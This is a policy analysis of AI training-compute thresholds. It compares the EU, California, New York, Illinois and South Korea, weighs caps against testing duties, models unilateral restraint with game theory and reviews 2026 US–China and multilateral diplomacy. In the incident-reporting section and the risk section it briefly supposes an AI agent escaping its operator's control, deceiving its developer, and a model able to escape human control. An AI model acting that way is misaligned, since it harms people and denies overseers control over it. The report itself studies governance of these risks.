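If nobody in a country trains above 10^25 FLOP, a territorial cap at that level stops no runs and closes no data centres. Leakage is undefined because there is no domestic reduction to measure it against. The country does give up the chance to host such training later. That chance may be worth little to a country without cheap power or AI companies, but it can matter sooner than a government expects. If the largest local run takes 10^23 FLOP and that figure grows fivefold each year, as it has for the largest runs worldwide, it would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than a year and a half.

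Some countries fall in between, with large data centres but no leading developer. A training cap there would reduce construction work, tax revenue and electricity sales, but any technological lead it put at risk would belong to another country. The data centres' owners would lose only part of their investment, because they could still run finished models for customers, which a training cap doesn't restrict.

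For a country that hosts no frontier training, a market-access rule is the more burdensome choice because it affects models that people already use. The burden depends heavily on the size of the market. If testing a model costs about €1 million, a developer will readily pay that to sell in the whole EU, but a developer that expects to earn €500,000 from a small country would lose money by complying and will probably stay away. The small country could avoid most of this by accepting test results from a larger market, but only for models that the larger market also tests. If its own threshold is 10^24 FLOP and the larger market's is 10^25, it would have to pay to test the models between the two thresholds or do without some of them.

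## Do different national thresholds split the rules or pull others up?

A developer that sells one model worldwide already has to check it against several compute thresholds. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one that three US states and South Korea use. If another country set a much lower one, developers might just have one more set of rules to track. Or they might find it easiest to meet the strictest rule everywhere, in which case that country's decision would raise standards abroad.

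### The thresholds that exist now

All the compute thresholds known to be in national, state or EU law are oversight triggers. None is a cap.

| Jurisdiction | Threshold, in FLOP | Applies from | What it triggers | Does fine-tuning count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 | August 2025 | Model evaluation, risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Yes, and so does making synthetic training data |
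| California | 10^26 | January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework | Yes |
| New York | 10^26 | January 2027 | Much the same, plus a filing on who owns the developer | Yes |
| Illinois | 10^26 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Yes |
| South Korea | 10^26 | January 2026 | Risk assessment and reduction, a system for handling safety incidents | The law counts "cumulative" training compute without naming fine-tuning |

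California, New York and Illinois share a definition of total training compute. The original wording, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, counts the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this almost word for word.

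*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the UK has no statutory threshold. US federal law has none either. A recent executive order created a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to set the threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Most other countries have no compute threshold to lower. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked at places that regulate AI without hosting a frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They sorted the relevant provisions into risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. They recorded an absence only after a standard search,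 and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it, and fifteen rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a measurable trigger such as training compute. Of the provisions, 22% are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, and none of the prohibitions takes effect at a defined level of capability.

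Schwab and colleagues chose their sample to cover a spread of regions and languages, so the percentages don't describe the whole world. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU look more thorough. Neither problem changes the count of compute triggers much. A compute treaty would give most of these countries their first compute threshold.

### One model under five laws

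Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it everywhere. The model exceeds the EU threshold but not those of the three states or South Korea. Under the EU rules, the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

If the developer then uses another 7 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model crosses all five thresholds.

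Now suppose South Korea lowers its threshold to 10^24 and keeps the same duties.

| Training compute, in FLOP | EU | California, New York, Illinois | South Korea today | South Korea at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Below | Above |
| 4 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Below | Above |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Above | Above |

A large developer would have to assess the 4 × 10^25 model for Korea too, but it could reuse most of its EU work. Its smaller models would be a bigger burden. If it sells ten models above 10^24 FLOP and only two exceed 10^25, it would have to assess two for the EU and ten for Korea.

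If Korea lowered its threshold to 10^24 FLOP, a smaller developer whose best model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cross a threshold in Korea and nowhere else. A foreign company could leave the Korean market, but a Korean one would have to comply. Schwab and colleagues found, from published estimates, that no developer based in their twenty jurisdictions had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so Korea's current threshold affects only foreign companies. The lower threshold would probably affect Korean companies as well. Korea could soften the effect by copying California's revenue test.

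Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, have the fewest options. A company that runs a chatbot can block Korean users or offer them a smaller model, but an open-weight developer releases one file that people in Seoul can copy from a server anywhere. The developer can exclude a country in the licence, as Meta did in 2024 when it denied EU users rights to the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, but that doesn't remove the copies people there have made. The developer would have to assess the model before release or accept that it was breaking Korean law.

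### Numbers, counting methods and duties

Different thresholds are the easiest kind of fragmentation to manage, because a developer can add up its training compute once and compare the total with each country's threshold. For a company at the frontier, a higher threshold abroad mostly means foreign duties start later. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, a developer at 4 × 10^25 FLOP will reach 10^26 in about seven months, and a tenfold gap between two thresholds amounts to a delay of about 17 months. The gap matters more to a developer that stays small, because it may never reach the higher threshold.

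Different ways of counting compute are harder to handle because a model can exceed the threshold under one law but not under another law with the same threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 4 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the EU total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25. The American definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so if California lowered its threshold to 10^25, the developer could argue that its total there was only 8 × 10^24.

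The laws also differ on whose compute counts. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses another 8 × 10^25 to improve it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company takes on the duties of a model's provider if its changes use more than a third of the original compute, here about 6.7 × 10^25. The start-up would therefore have those duties in the EU. In California it probably would not be a frontier developer, because the law counts the compute the company itself has used, and 8 × 10^25 is below the 10^26 threshold.

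Some techniques are hard to count under any of these laws. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" model outside the EU, never sell it there, and use it to train a smaller "student" that stays below 10^25. Harned also cites an experiment in which six open models working together outperformed GPT-4o on one benchmark. A regulator could count those as six separate models or as one model with their combined compute, and the thresholds don't specify which.

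The third difference is in the duties that apply once a model crosses the threshold. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and the EU requires a report "without undue delay". All three states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definitions of an incident also differ. Suppose an AI agent escapes its operator's control and causes $400 million of property damage but injures nobody. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, so the developer would have to report it. The state laws cover loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and property damage only above $1 billion. Under those laws, the developer would have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of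 catastrophe.

A treaty that set one method for counting compute would resolve disagreements over counting even if every country kept its own threshold. The treaty would have to specify whether synthetic data counts, how to treat teacher models and merged models, and when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it. Each model would then have one agreed total. A model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 would be above a threshold of 10^24 or 10^25 and below one of 10^26. A country could lower its threshold without making developers recalculate their models' totals.

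The shared method would leave the duties as they are, so a developer could know exactly which thresholds it had crossed and still face three reporting deadlines and two definitions of an incident. *Beyond Training* also finds that existing thresholds count training compute and attach no duties to inference, the computing a model uses to produce its answers. A treaty that copied this approach would miss gains from inference in every country.

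### How a strict rule can spread

Strict rules can instead pull others up. The political scientist David Vogel described this in *Trading Up* (1995) and called it the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they built cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the improvement, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere and some reason to want them imposed on competitors.

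The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar pattern for the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies adjust to EU rules and then apply them worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. Foreign governments may later adopt the rules too, sometimes at the request of companies that already comply. Bradford gives five conditions for this pattern: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, the political will to make them strict, a regulated target that cannot easily move away, and a product or practice that companies cannot cheaply vary between markets.

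The EU and California markets are easily large enough to influence developers elsewhere, since few leading developers would give up either one. The state laws also apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which Crowell & Moring takes to mean effectively every major developer in the world. South Korea has less influence, and a small country with a threshold of 10^24 would have even less.

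Enforcement capacity is weaker. Regulators rely on the compute figures developers report, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. The size of the penalty matters too. The Commission can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, whereas the maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That fine is too small to make a large company comply, though concern for its reputation might.

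Political will is hard to judge from a law's text. The EU has written strict rules but postponed some of them, and most of the pressure on its compute threshold is to raise it.

Whether a rule meets the fourth condition for the Brussels effect depends on its form. A market-access rule meets it because customers rarely move to another country to get a different chatbot. A territorial rule on training is unlikely to produce the effect because developers can train elsewhere.

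There is more dispute over whether developers can cheaply treat markets differently. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI developers can easily follow different rules in different markets. When the EU's data protection law took effect, companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing personal data, and it made little sense to maintain a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documents. Christoph makes a partial exception for frontier models, because rules on reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself.

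Iradukunda (2025), whom they also discuss, argues instead that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that have signed it. The code's safety measures apply to the model as a whole, so a developer that makes its model refuse to help with biological weapons would have to do extra work to remove that protection for customers outside Europe.

Both arguments seem right about different duties. A developer can easily limit filing a form with a regulator to one country, but a change to the model's weights usually applies in every country where the model is offered.

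### Did the American states copy one another?

The three state laws are the clearest case of copying so far. California enacted its law first, in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June, but Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise replaced much of the bill, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the result as nearly identical to California's law, though stronger in some areas.

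This copying weakened the New York bill. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the original bill used the cost of training compute to decide which developers it covered, and that the amendments substituted California's revenue test and lowered the penalties. The original would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. New York did keep its 72-hour reporting deadline.

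Illinois then moved toward stricter rules. It chose New York's 72-hour deadline over California's 15-day one, and New York's maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations over California's $1 million. It also required the independent audit that supporters had failed to get into the two earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

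Lawyers disagree about what to call the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it a "de facto national compliance standard", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it another piece of an "emerging patchwork". The three states use the same compute threshold and counting method but impose different duties, so a developer can use one compute total for all three but has to track each state's deadlines and audits separately.

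No state lowered the threshold itself. The number 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The same number appeared in California's first frontier AI bill, which the governor vetoed, and then in the three laws. Lawmakers may have kept it because developers already knew it, or because it covered few companies. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed it now, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. So states may tighten duties without changing a familiar threshold, and a country that lowered its threshold to 10^24 could not assume that others would follow.

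From January 2027, California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definition of a frontier model, taking account of thresholds in international standards and federal law. The department could therefore consider a threshold agreed by treaty as part of that formal review, though the legislature would still have to act. A threshold that one foreign country chose for itself would carry less weight.

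### Has the EU's rule spread?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 has not spread in law. South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample that has voluntarily passed binding duties on general-purpose AI developers, and it chose 10^26. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria have drafted duties to assess risk, but none had enacted them by the end of July 2026. If those bills pass, the evidence for a Brussels effect will be stronger, though countries can adopt a duty to assess risk without adopting the EU's threshold.

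The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have made the EU's influence explicit. It would have shielded developers from liability for some severe harms if they met certain safety conditions, which they could have done by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. There is no sign that the bill became law. It also offered EU compliance as a way to limit liability, whereas Bradford's theory concerns companies and governments adopting strict rules as their own standard.

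The EU's delays also make the AI Act a less attractive model. Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule for several duties on high-risk AI systems (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Those duties, which cover uses such as hiring, now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, so the delay is only indirect evidence about the compute threshold. The same package removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid throughout the EU. The most detailed safety rules for large models therefore apply only to companies that choose to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

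Anton Leicht, another critic whose argument Schwab and colleagues describe, thinks the conditions that once helped EU rules spread abroad no longer exist. Earlier EU technology laws attracted little political attention in other countries. The US government now treats control over American AI companies as a strategic matter, which makes quiet adoption of EU rules less likely.

Company behaviour is harder to interpret than legislation. Large developers publish safety frameworks that people everywhere can read, but according to both California's and New York's laws, the major developers were already doing this voluntarily before the states made it compulsory. To show that the laws changed behaviour worldwide, a study would need to find something that companies began doing only after the laws took effect and then also did outside those markets. No such study is known.

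### Why a test could travel when a cap would not

A testing duty has a good chance of spreading to other countries through companies, because they can reuse the results. Once a developer has tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge to satisfy one country, it can show the results to another at very little extra expense. If the test reveals a problem, the developer will usually fix the model that it sells everywhere. The developer may also support a similar duty abroad, because competitors would then have to pay for tests too.

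Disclosures can reach other countries without any decision by the developer. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks online, so officials in Seoul or Nairobi can read them. But all three states exempt incident reports from public records laws, so other countries will learn little from them unless governments agree to share them.

This works only if countries require the same things of developers. If Korea required a test at 10^24 FLOP and Japan later wanted one, developers could offer Japan the Korean results. If each country insisted on its own laboratory and test questions, every new rule would add a separate cost, and companies would be more likely to resist the next one.

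A compute cap gives companies no reason to follow it in other countries. If the cap covers only training inside the country, a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. If Korea instead banned the sale of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a developer that had trained a 4 × 10^25 FLOP model could train a separate small one for Korean customers with only 2.5% more compute. Applying the Korean limit worldwide would mean withdrawing the larger model from every other market, which would cost far more than maintaining two versions. A double-hulled tanker could serve every route, but a capped model would be less useful than the larger one wherever both are legal.

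Some companies might still want a cap to spread. A developer with very efficient algorithms could do well if nobody were allowed to exceed 10^24 FLOP, just as makers of substitutes for HFCs gained from limits on the older chemicals. But the companies with the most money and influence have built their businesses on large training runs, and a worldwide cap would take away their main advantage. Other governments could copy a cap because they feared the same dangers, but most of the industry would oppose them. A government that copied a testing duty could count on some support from companies that already tested their models.

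## Does tightening alone help or hinder a later agreement?

A country that lowers its own compute threshold while a treaty is deadlocked changes what the governments blocking the treaty stand to gain from a deal. Doing so might show them that restraint is manageable, or it might give away the one concession they wanted. Most formal work on this question comes from economists who study cross-border pollution.

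### When one country's restraint lets another do less

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, built the best-known model. In it, two countries suffer from the same total emissions, but each pays only for its own cuts. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model and explains why the second country cuts less when the first cuts more.

To apply the idea to AI, suppose countries A and B can each hold back some risky training, measured in arbitrary units. Both benefit from the total held back, *Q*, while each bears the cost of its own share, *q*. The first units are the most valuable, and each further unit costs more than the last:

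Net benefit to a country = 12*Q* − *Q*²/2 − *q*²

Each country adds restraint until the value of a little more, 12 − *Q*, equals its cost, 2*q*. B's best choice is therefore (12 − *q*_A)/3, and A's is (12 − *q*_B)/3. Both countries are making their best choice only when each holds back 3 units.

Now A decides to do more than is in its own interest. Hoel represents this with an extra term, *h* × *q*, for the satisfaction a country gets from its own cuts. If *h* is 8, A holds back 6 units. B then lowers its restraint to (12 − 6)/3, or 2 units. A has added three units and B has withdrawn one, so the total rises by two.

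| Situation | A holds back | B holds back | Total | Net benefit to A | Net benefit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own interest | 3 | 3 | 6 | 45 | 45 |
| A goes to 6 alone | 6 | 2 | 8 | 28 | 60 |
| Equal agreement | 4 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 48 |

The net benefits leave out A's satisfaction from setting an example.

A has also weakened its bargaining position. At the start, B would have signed the equal agreement, because it would have gone from 45 to 48. Once A has acted, B has 60 without signing, so it would sign only if A paid it at least 12.

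Acting alone can leave the world with less restraint than a treaty would. If A had gone to 4.5 units, B would have chosen 2.5. B's net benefit would then be 53.25, still more than the agreement offers, so B would refuse to sign and the total would stay at 7 units instead of the treaty's 8. According to Brandt, Hoel found that a unilateral cut at best lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself, and at worst may raise them. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for campaigners to push their government into acting alone.

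It is unclear how well this describes AI. B relaxes only because extra restraint is worth less to it when A does more. If every training run carried the same risk regardless of the others, B would not react at all. Competition between developers could make a country either more or less restrained when a leading rival slows down. It may feel less pressure to cut corners, or it may see a chance to take the lead and train more. In the first case, one country's restraint encourages the other's, which is the opposite of what Hoel assumed.

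### Giving up a bargaining chip

In *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (2014), Kai Konrad and Marcel Thum studied negotiations in which governments don't know one another's costs. They found that a country makes an efficient agreement less likely if it commits to emissions cuts before the talks begin.

Suppose B values A's restraint at 4 and its own at 2. Restraint would cost B between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and only B knows the figure. If A offers to restrain itself only if B does too, B gains 6 by agreeing, so it accepts if its cost is below 6, which has a 60% chance. If A has already restrained itself, B keeps that benefit whatever it does. B then gains only 2 by joining, and the chance that it accepts falls to 20%. A could offer money to make up the difference, but it would have to guess how much B needs, and the talks would fail if it guessed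 too low.

Letting countries tighten alone may also relieve the pressure to revise the treaty. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain could switch to lorries. Similarly, a government blocking a lower cap in a deadlocked compute treaty could tell the others to use the stricter-measures clause and stop asking. Voters in a country that tightened alone might also feel protected by its cap, although the cap doesn't restrict models trained elsewhere.

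Asbestos gives some evidence against the worry that countries that tighten alone will stop pushing for an agreement. Twenty years after banning it, Australia was still proposing ways around the veto in the Rotterdam Convention. A country that uses a stricter-measures clause also keeps its vote, whereas Hirschman's rail customers who switched to lorries had stopped caring about the trains. If the treaty allowed no stricter measures, a frustrated government might leave it.

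### What acting first can reveal

Brandt argues that a country can sometimes help by acting alone, because doing so shows others that restraint costs little. In Brandt's model, governments don't know what cuts will cost, but the cost is similar everywhere. One country pays to find out and learns that the cost is low. Others would have no reason to believe an announcement, because the country would want them to cut more even if the cost were high. It can convince them only by making cuts so large that it would not make them if the cost were high.

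In the earlier example, B believed that the cost of a little more restraint was 2*q*. Suppose B sees A hold back 6 units and concludes that the true cost is *q*. B's best response is then to hold back 3 units instead of 2, which cancels the free-riding. If both countries then act on the true cost, each holds back 4 units, and they reach the same total as the equal agreement without signing one.

The result depends on the two countries having similar costs. If their costs are unrelated, a country that can restrain itself at low cost has reason to hide this, because others would leave more of the restraint to it.

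That condition makes the argument stronger for an oversight trigger than for a cap. Large developers sell the same models in many countries, so if testing delays a release by two weeks in one country, others can expect a similar delay. A cap would cost the United States far more than it would cost Finland, so the US government would learn nothing from a Finnish ban on training above 10^24 FLOP about how such a ban would affect OpenAI.

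Brandt also warns of a "curse" on the country that moves first, which is likely to have overestimated how much others will follow. Suppose five governments guess that the others would respond with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of restraint, and the true figure is 2. The government that expects 4 is the most likely to act, and it will get half of what it hoped for. A country thinking of going first should therefore distrust its own optimism about how much others will follow.

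Laboratory experiments support the idea that a first mover can persuade others by revealing information. Brandt's model resembles one by the economist Benjamin Hermalin, in which a better-informed leader works hard to convince followers that the effort is worthwhile. Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested that idea in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (2007). Pairs of volunteers chose whether to pay into a joint project whose return varied. Going first raised both contributions and earnings when only the first mover knew the return, but made no difference when both players knew it.

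A second experiment found that leading by example can raise contributions even when the leader has no secret information. Werner Güth and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, had one member of each group contribute before the rest. Contributions were higher than in groups where everyone contributed at once, and higher still when the leader could exclude a member. A market-access rule gives a country some of that power, since it can shut out developers that ignore its threshold. But a laboratory volunteer risks only a few euros and doesn't answer to voters or an arms industry, so these results are weak evidence of how the US or Chinese government would behave.

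Acting first may also show that a government is sincere. A leading AI country that demands a worldwide cap while its own companies keep training will look as if it wants to preserve its lead. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that India has long argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities. A government that had stopped its own profitable training runs could answer that suspicion more convincingly than one that had none to stop.

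A country that tightens its rules first can also win companies' support for a common rule, though for AI this is more likely with a testing requirement than with a cap.

### How much risk falls in the meantime?

A country might accept a weaker bargaining position if its own restraint made the world much safer. Suppose developers carry out ten frontier training runs a year, two of them in the country that tightens its cap. The country stops both, and nobody moves or replaces them.

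If the runs are equally dangerous and the risks add up, stopping two of the ten cuts the risk by at most a fifth. Suppose each run independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% with ten runs and 7.7% with eight, a reduction of 19%. If one of the two runs moves abroad instead of stopping, the reduction is about 10%.

The result is very different if the risk depends only on the most capable run. That would be the case if the main danger were the first model able to escape human control, since weaker models would add little to it. If the two stopped runs rank third and sixth in capability, stopping them does not change the risk.

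| The two stopped runs | Risk if equal risks add up | Risk if the most capable run sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank first and second | Falls by about a fifth | Falls to the level of the third |
| Rank first and sixth | Falls by about a fifth | Falls to the level of the second |
| Rank third and sixth | Falls by about a fifth | Does not change |
| Move abroad unchanged | Does not change | Does not change |

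Stopping the largest run may only delay the danger. If that run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the second largest uses 4 × 10^26, and the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the second developer will reach the leader's old level in about seven weeks, or sooner with better algorithms.

Acting alone could also raise the risk if the country that tightens has the more careful developers. Suppose its two runs each carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, because inspectors watch them, and the other eight carry 1% each. The total risk is roughly 9%. If both runs move to a country without inspectors and become as dangerous as the rest, it rises to 10%.

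Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would bring a delay of about six months. They think that if the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough judgements from 2025, and Scher and colleagues add that no one knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence.

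Six months is short compared with the time governments need to agree. Even the quickest of the treaty responses to national action, the double-hull rules for tankers, took about two years. An American pause would help a treaty mainly if the talks were nearly finished when the pause began. The pause might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving researchers time to study a dangerous model. By the same calculation, a pause in a country without a frontier developer would cause no delay.

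### The countries calling for control

The governments most interested in stricter rules do not host frontier training. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two political leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed it at the start. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

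They called on companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, support verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The appeal doesn't propose a training cap, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not directly suggest slowing AI down. It isn't binding and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were not among the first signatories.

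In the example of ten frontier runs, all ten would probably be in the United States and China. The Indian Express opinion piece *AI global governance needs China to sign on* calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. If all twenty signatory countries capped training on their own soil, they might not stop any frontier runs. Hoel's worry would then hardly apply, because there would be no new restraint for Washington or Beijing to exploit. But the cap also wouldn't reduce much risk or prove that anyone else could tolerate one.

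Some signatories host, or hope to host, foreign companies' data centres. After his November trip to Asia, President Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, the signatories will have less AI training to restrict.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, does not think these governments should wait for a new institution, because a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that the EU and the United States could already hold the leading developers to account by enforcing existing laws, including those against computer attacks. That would avoid the bargaining problem, since a country gives up nothing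 in a negotiation by enforcing laws it already has.

### What the United States and China agreed in November

In September the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, set up their own dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by ChinaTechNews.com's staff, quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the US statement has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The next exchange was due in November.

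VOA (2026) reported just before the leaders met that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. The incident channel was not yet working, and the Tribune had already pointed out that the governments had no shared definition of an incident, so neither knew when to use it.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. Later that month,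 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. The meeting is not known to have produced any limit on training compute.

Competition continued alongside the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the race for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

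Conditions are poor for a unilateral cap in either country because each government describes the other as a rival and neither can yet check the other's claims about training. If one halted voluntarily, the other could easily exploit it. The September and November statements at least give each government a place to make the other an offer.

### Tightening as a group

A group of cautious countries can avoid some of the disadvantages of acting alone. Companies can't escape the group's rules by moving from one member to another, and developers can use one set of test results in every member country. Retaliation is also harder, because an American tariff or chip restriction that would frighten Norway would be a much larger step against the EU, Canada and Australia together.

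The September signatories would first have to overcome legal and political limits. Eight of the twenty countries belong to the EU, where the AI Act leaves little room for national thresholds on models offered for sale. The Commission's president also signed, so the obvious route is for the Commission to lower the EU's threshold and for the other signatories to match it. But most of the pressure on the Commission is to raise the threshold.

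Other alliances also discourage countries from joining a shared rule. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA lists Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the partners, and all three also signed the September appeal. They may hesitate to join a rule that Washington regards as an attack on its companies.

A group could also provoke a rival one. The Indian Express piece warns that a regime without Beijing would become a Western club and encourage a parallel Chinese bloc of standards. China has already proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation. The piece cites UN talks on computer security, which deadlocked in 2017 and split into one process sponsored by Russia and another backed by the United States. Both later reaffirmed the same eleven norms, so the split did not undo what the countries had already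 agreed. However, those norms were voluntary, and a compute cap would constrain the countries that accepted it much more.

A group's best leverage is probably what it buys and sells. Its members have large markets for AI services, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A shared testing requirement for models sold in those markets would affect American and Chinese developers immediately, whereas a shared ban on training within members' borders would not.

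### Offers that depend on others

A country can keep its bargaining chip by promising to tighten only if others do. In the earlier example, A could offer to hold back 4 units if B did the same, and otherwise to stay at 3. B would get 48 by accepting and 45 by refusing, so it should accept if it believes A would otherwise stay at 3.

In March 2007, EU leaders unilaterally committed to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2020. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries accepted comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. Governments failed to agree on binding targets at the Copenhagen summit in 2009. The EU repeated the offer afterwards but never raised its target to 30%.

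The terms "comparable" and "adequately" in the offer had no agreed meaning, so no government could know which pledge would trigger the higher target. The extra ten percentage points were also worth little to the United States or China compared with what their own cuts would cost.

The expected cost of the EU's offer to cut emissions by 30% fell while the EU waited. A recession lowered emissions, and in May 2010 the Commission estimated that the cut would cost €81 billion a year by 2020, only €11 billion more than it had once expected to pay for a 20% cut. Some governments wanted to go further regardless, but Poland and others resisted. By 2020 the emissions of the 27 remaining members were about 31% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic. The EU had withheld a pledge it could have met, without getting anything in return.

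An AI offer could be more precise. A government might pass a law that lowers its cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP three months after countries with 80% of the world's AI computing power adopt the same cap. The old cap would return if any of those countries repealed theirs. Everyone would know what triggers the change, and no developer would face the lower cap while its main rivals were free of it. The countries would still need a way to check one another's training, as treaty negotiators would.

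A conditional cap makes nothing safer until other governments respond, and if every government makes its restraint conditional, all of them may wait. A country can reduce this problem by requiring testing above 10^24 FLOP immediately and keeping only the cap conditional. Tests cost little and produce evidence that other governments can use.

Such an offer would have the most influence if it came from the United States or China, because each wants the other's developers to stop. The September signatories would gain very little by promising to cap their own training. They would do better to make access to their markets or chip-making equipment depend on what the United States and China do, though that would risk the retaliation that most of them are trying to avoid.
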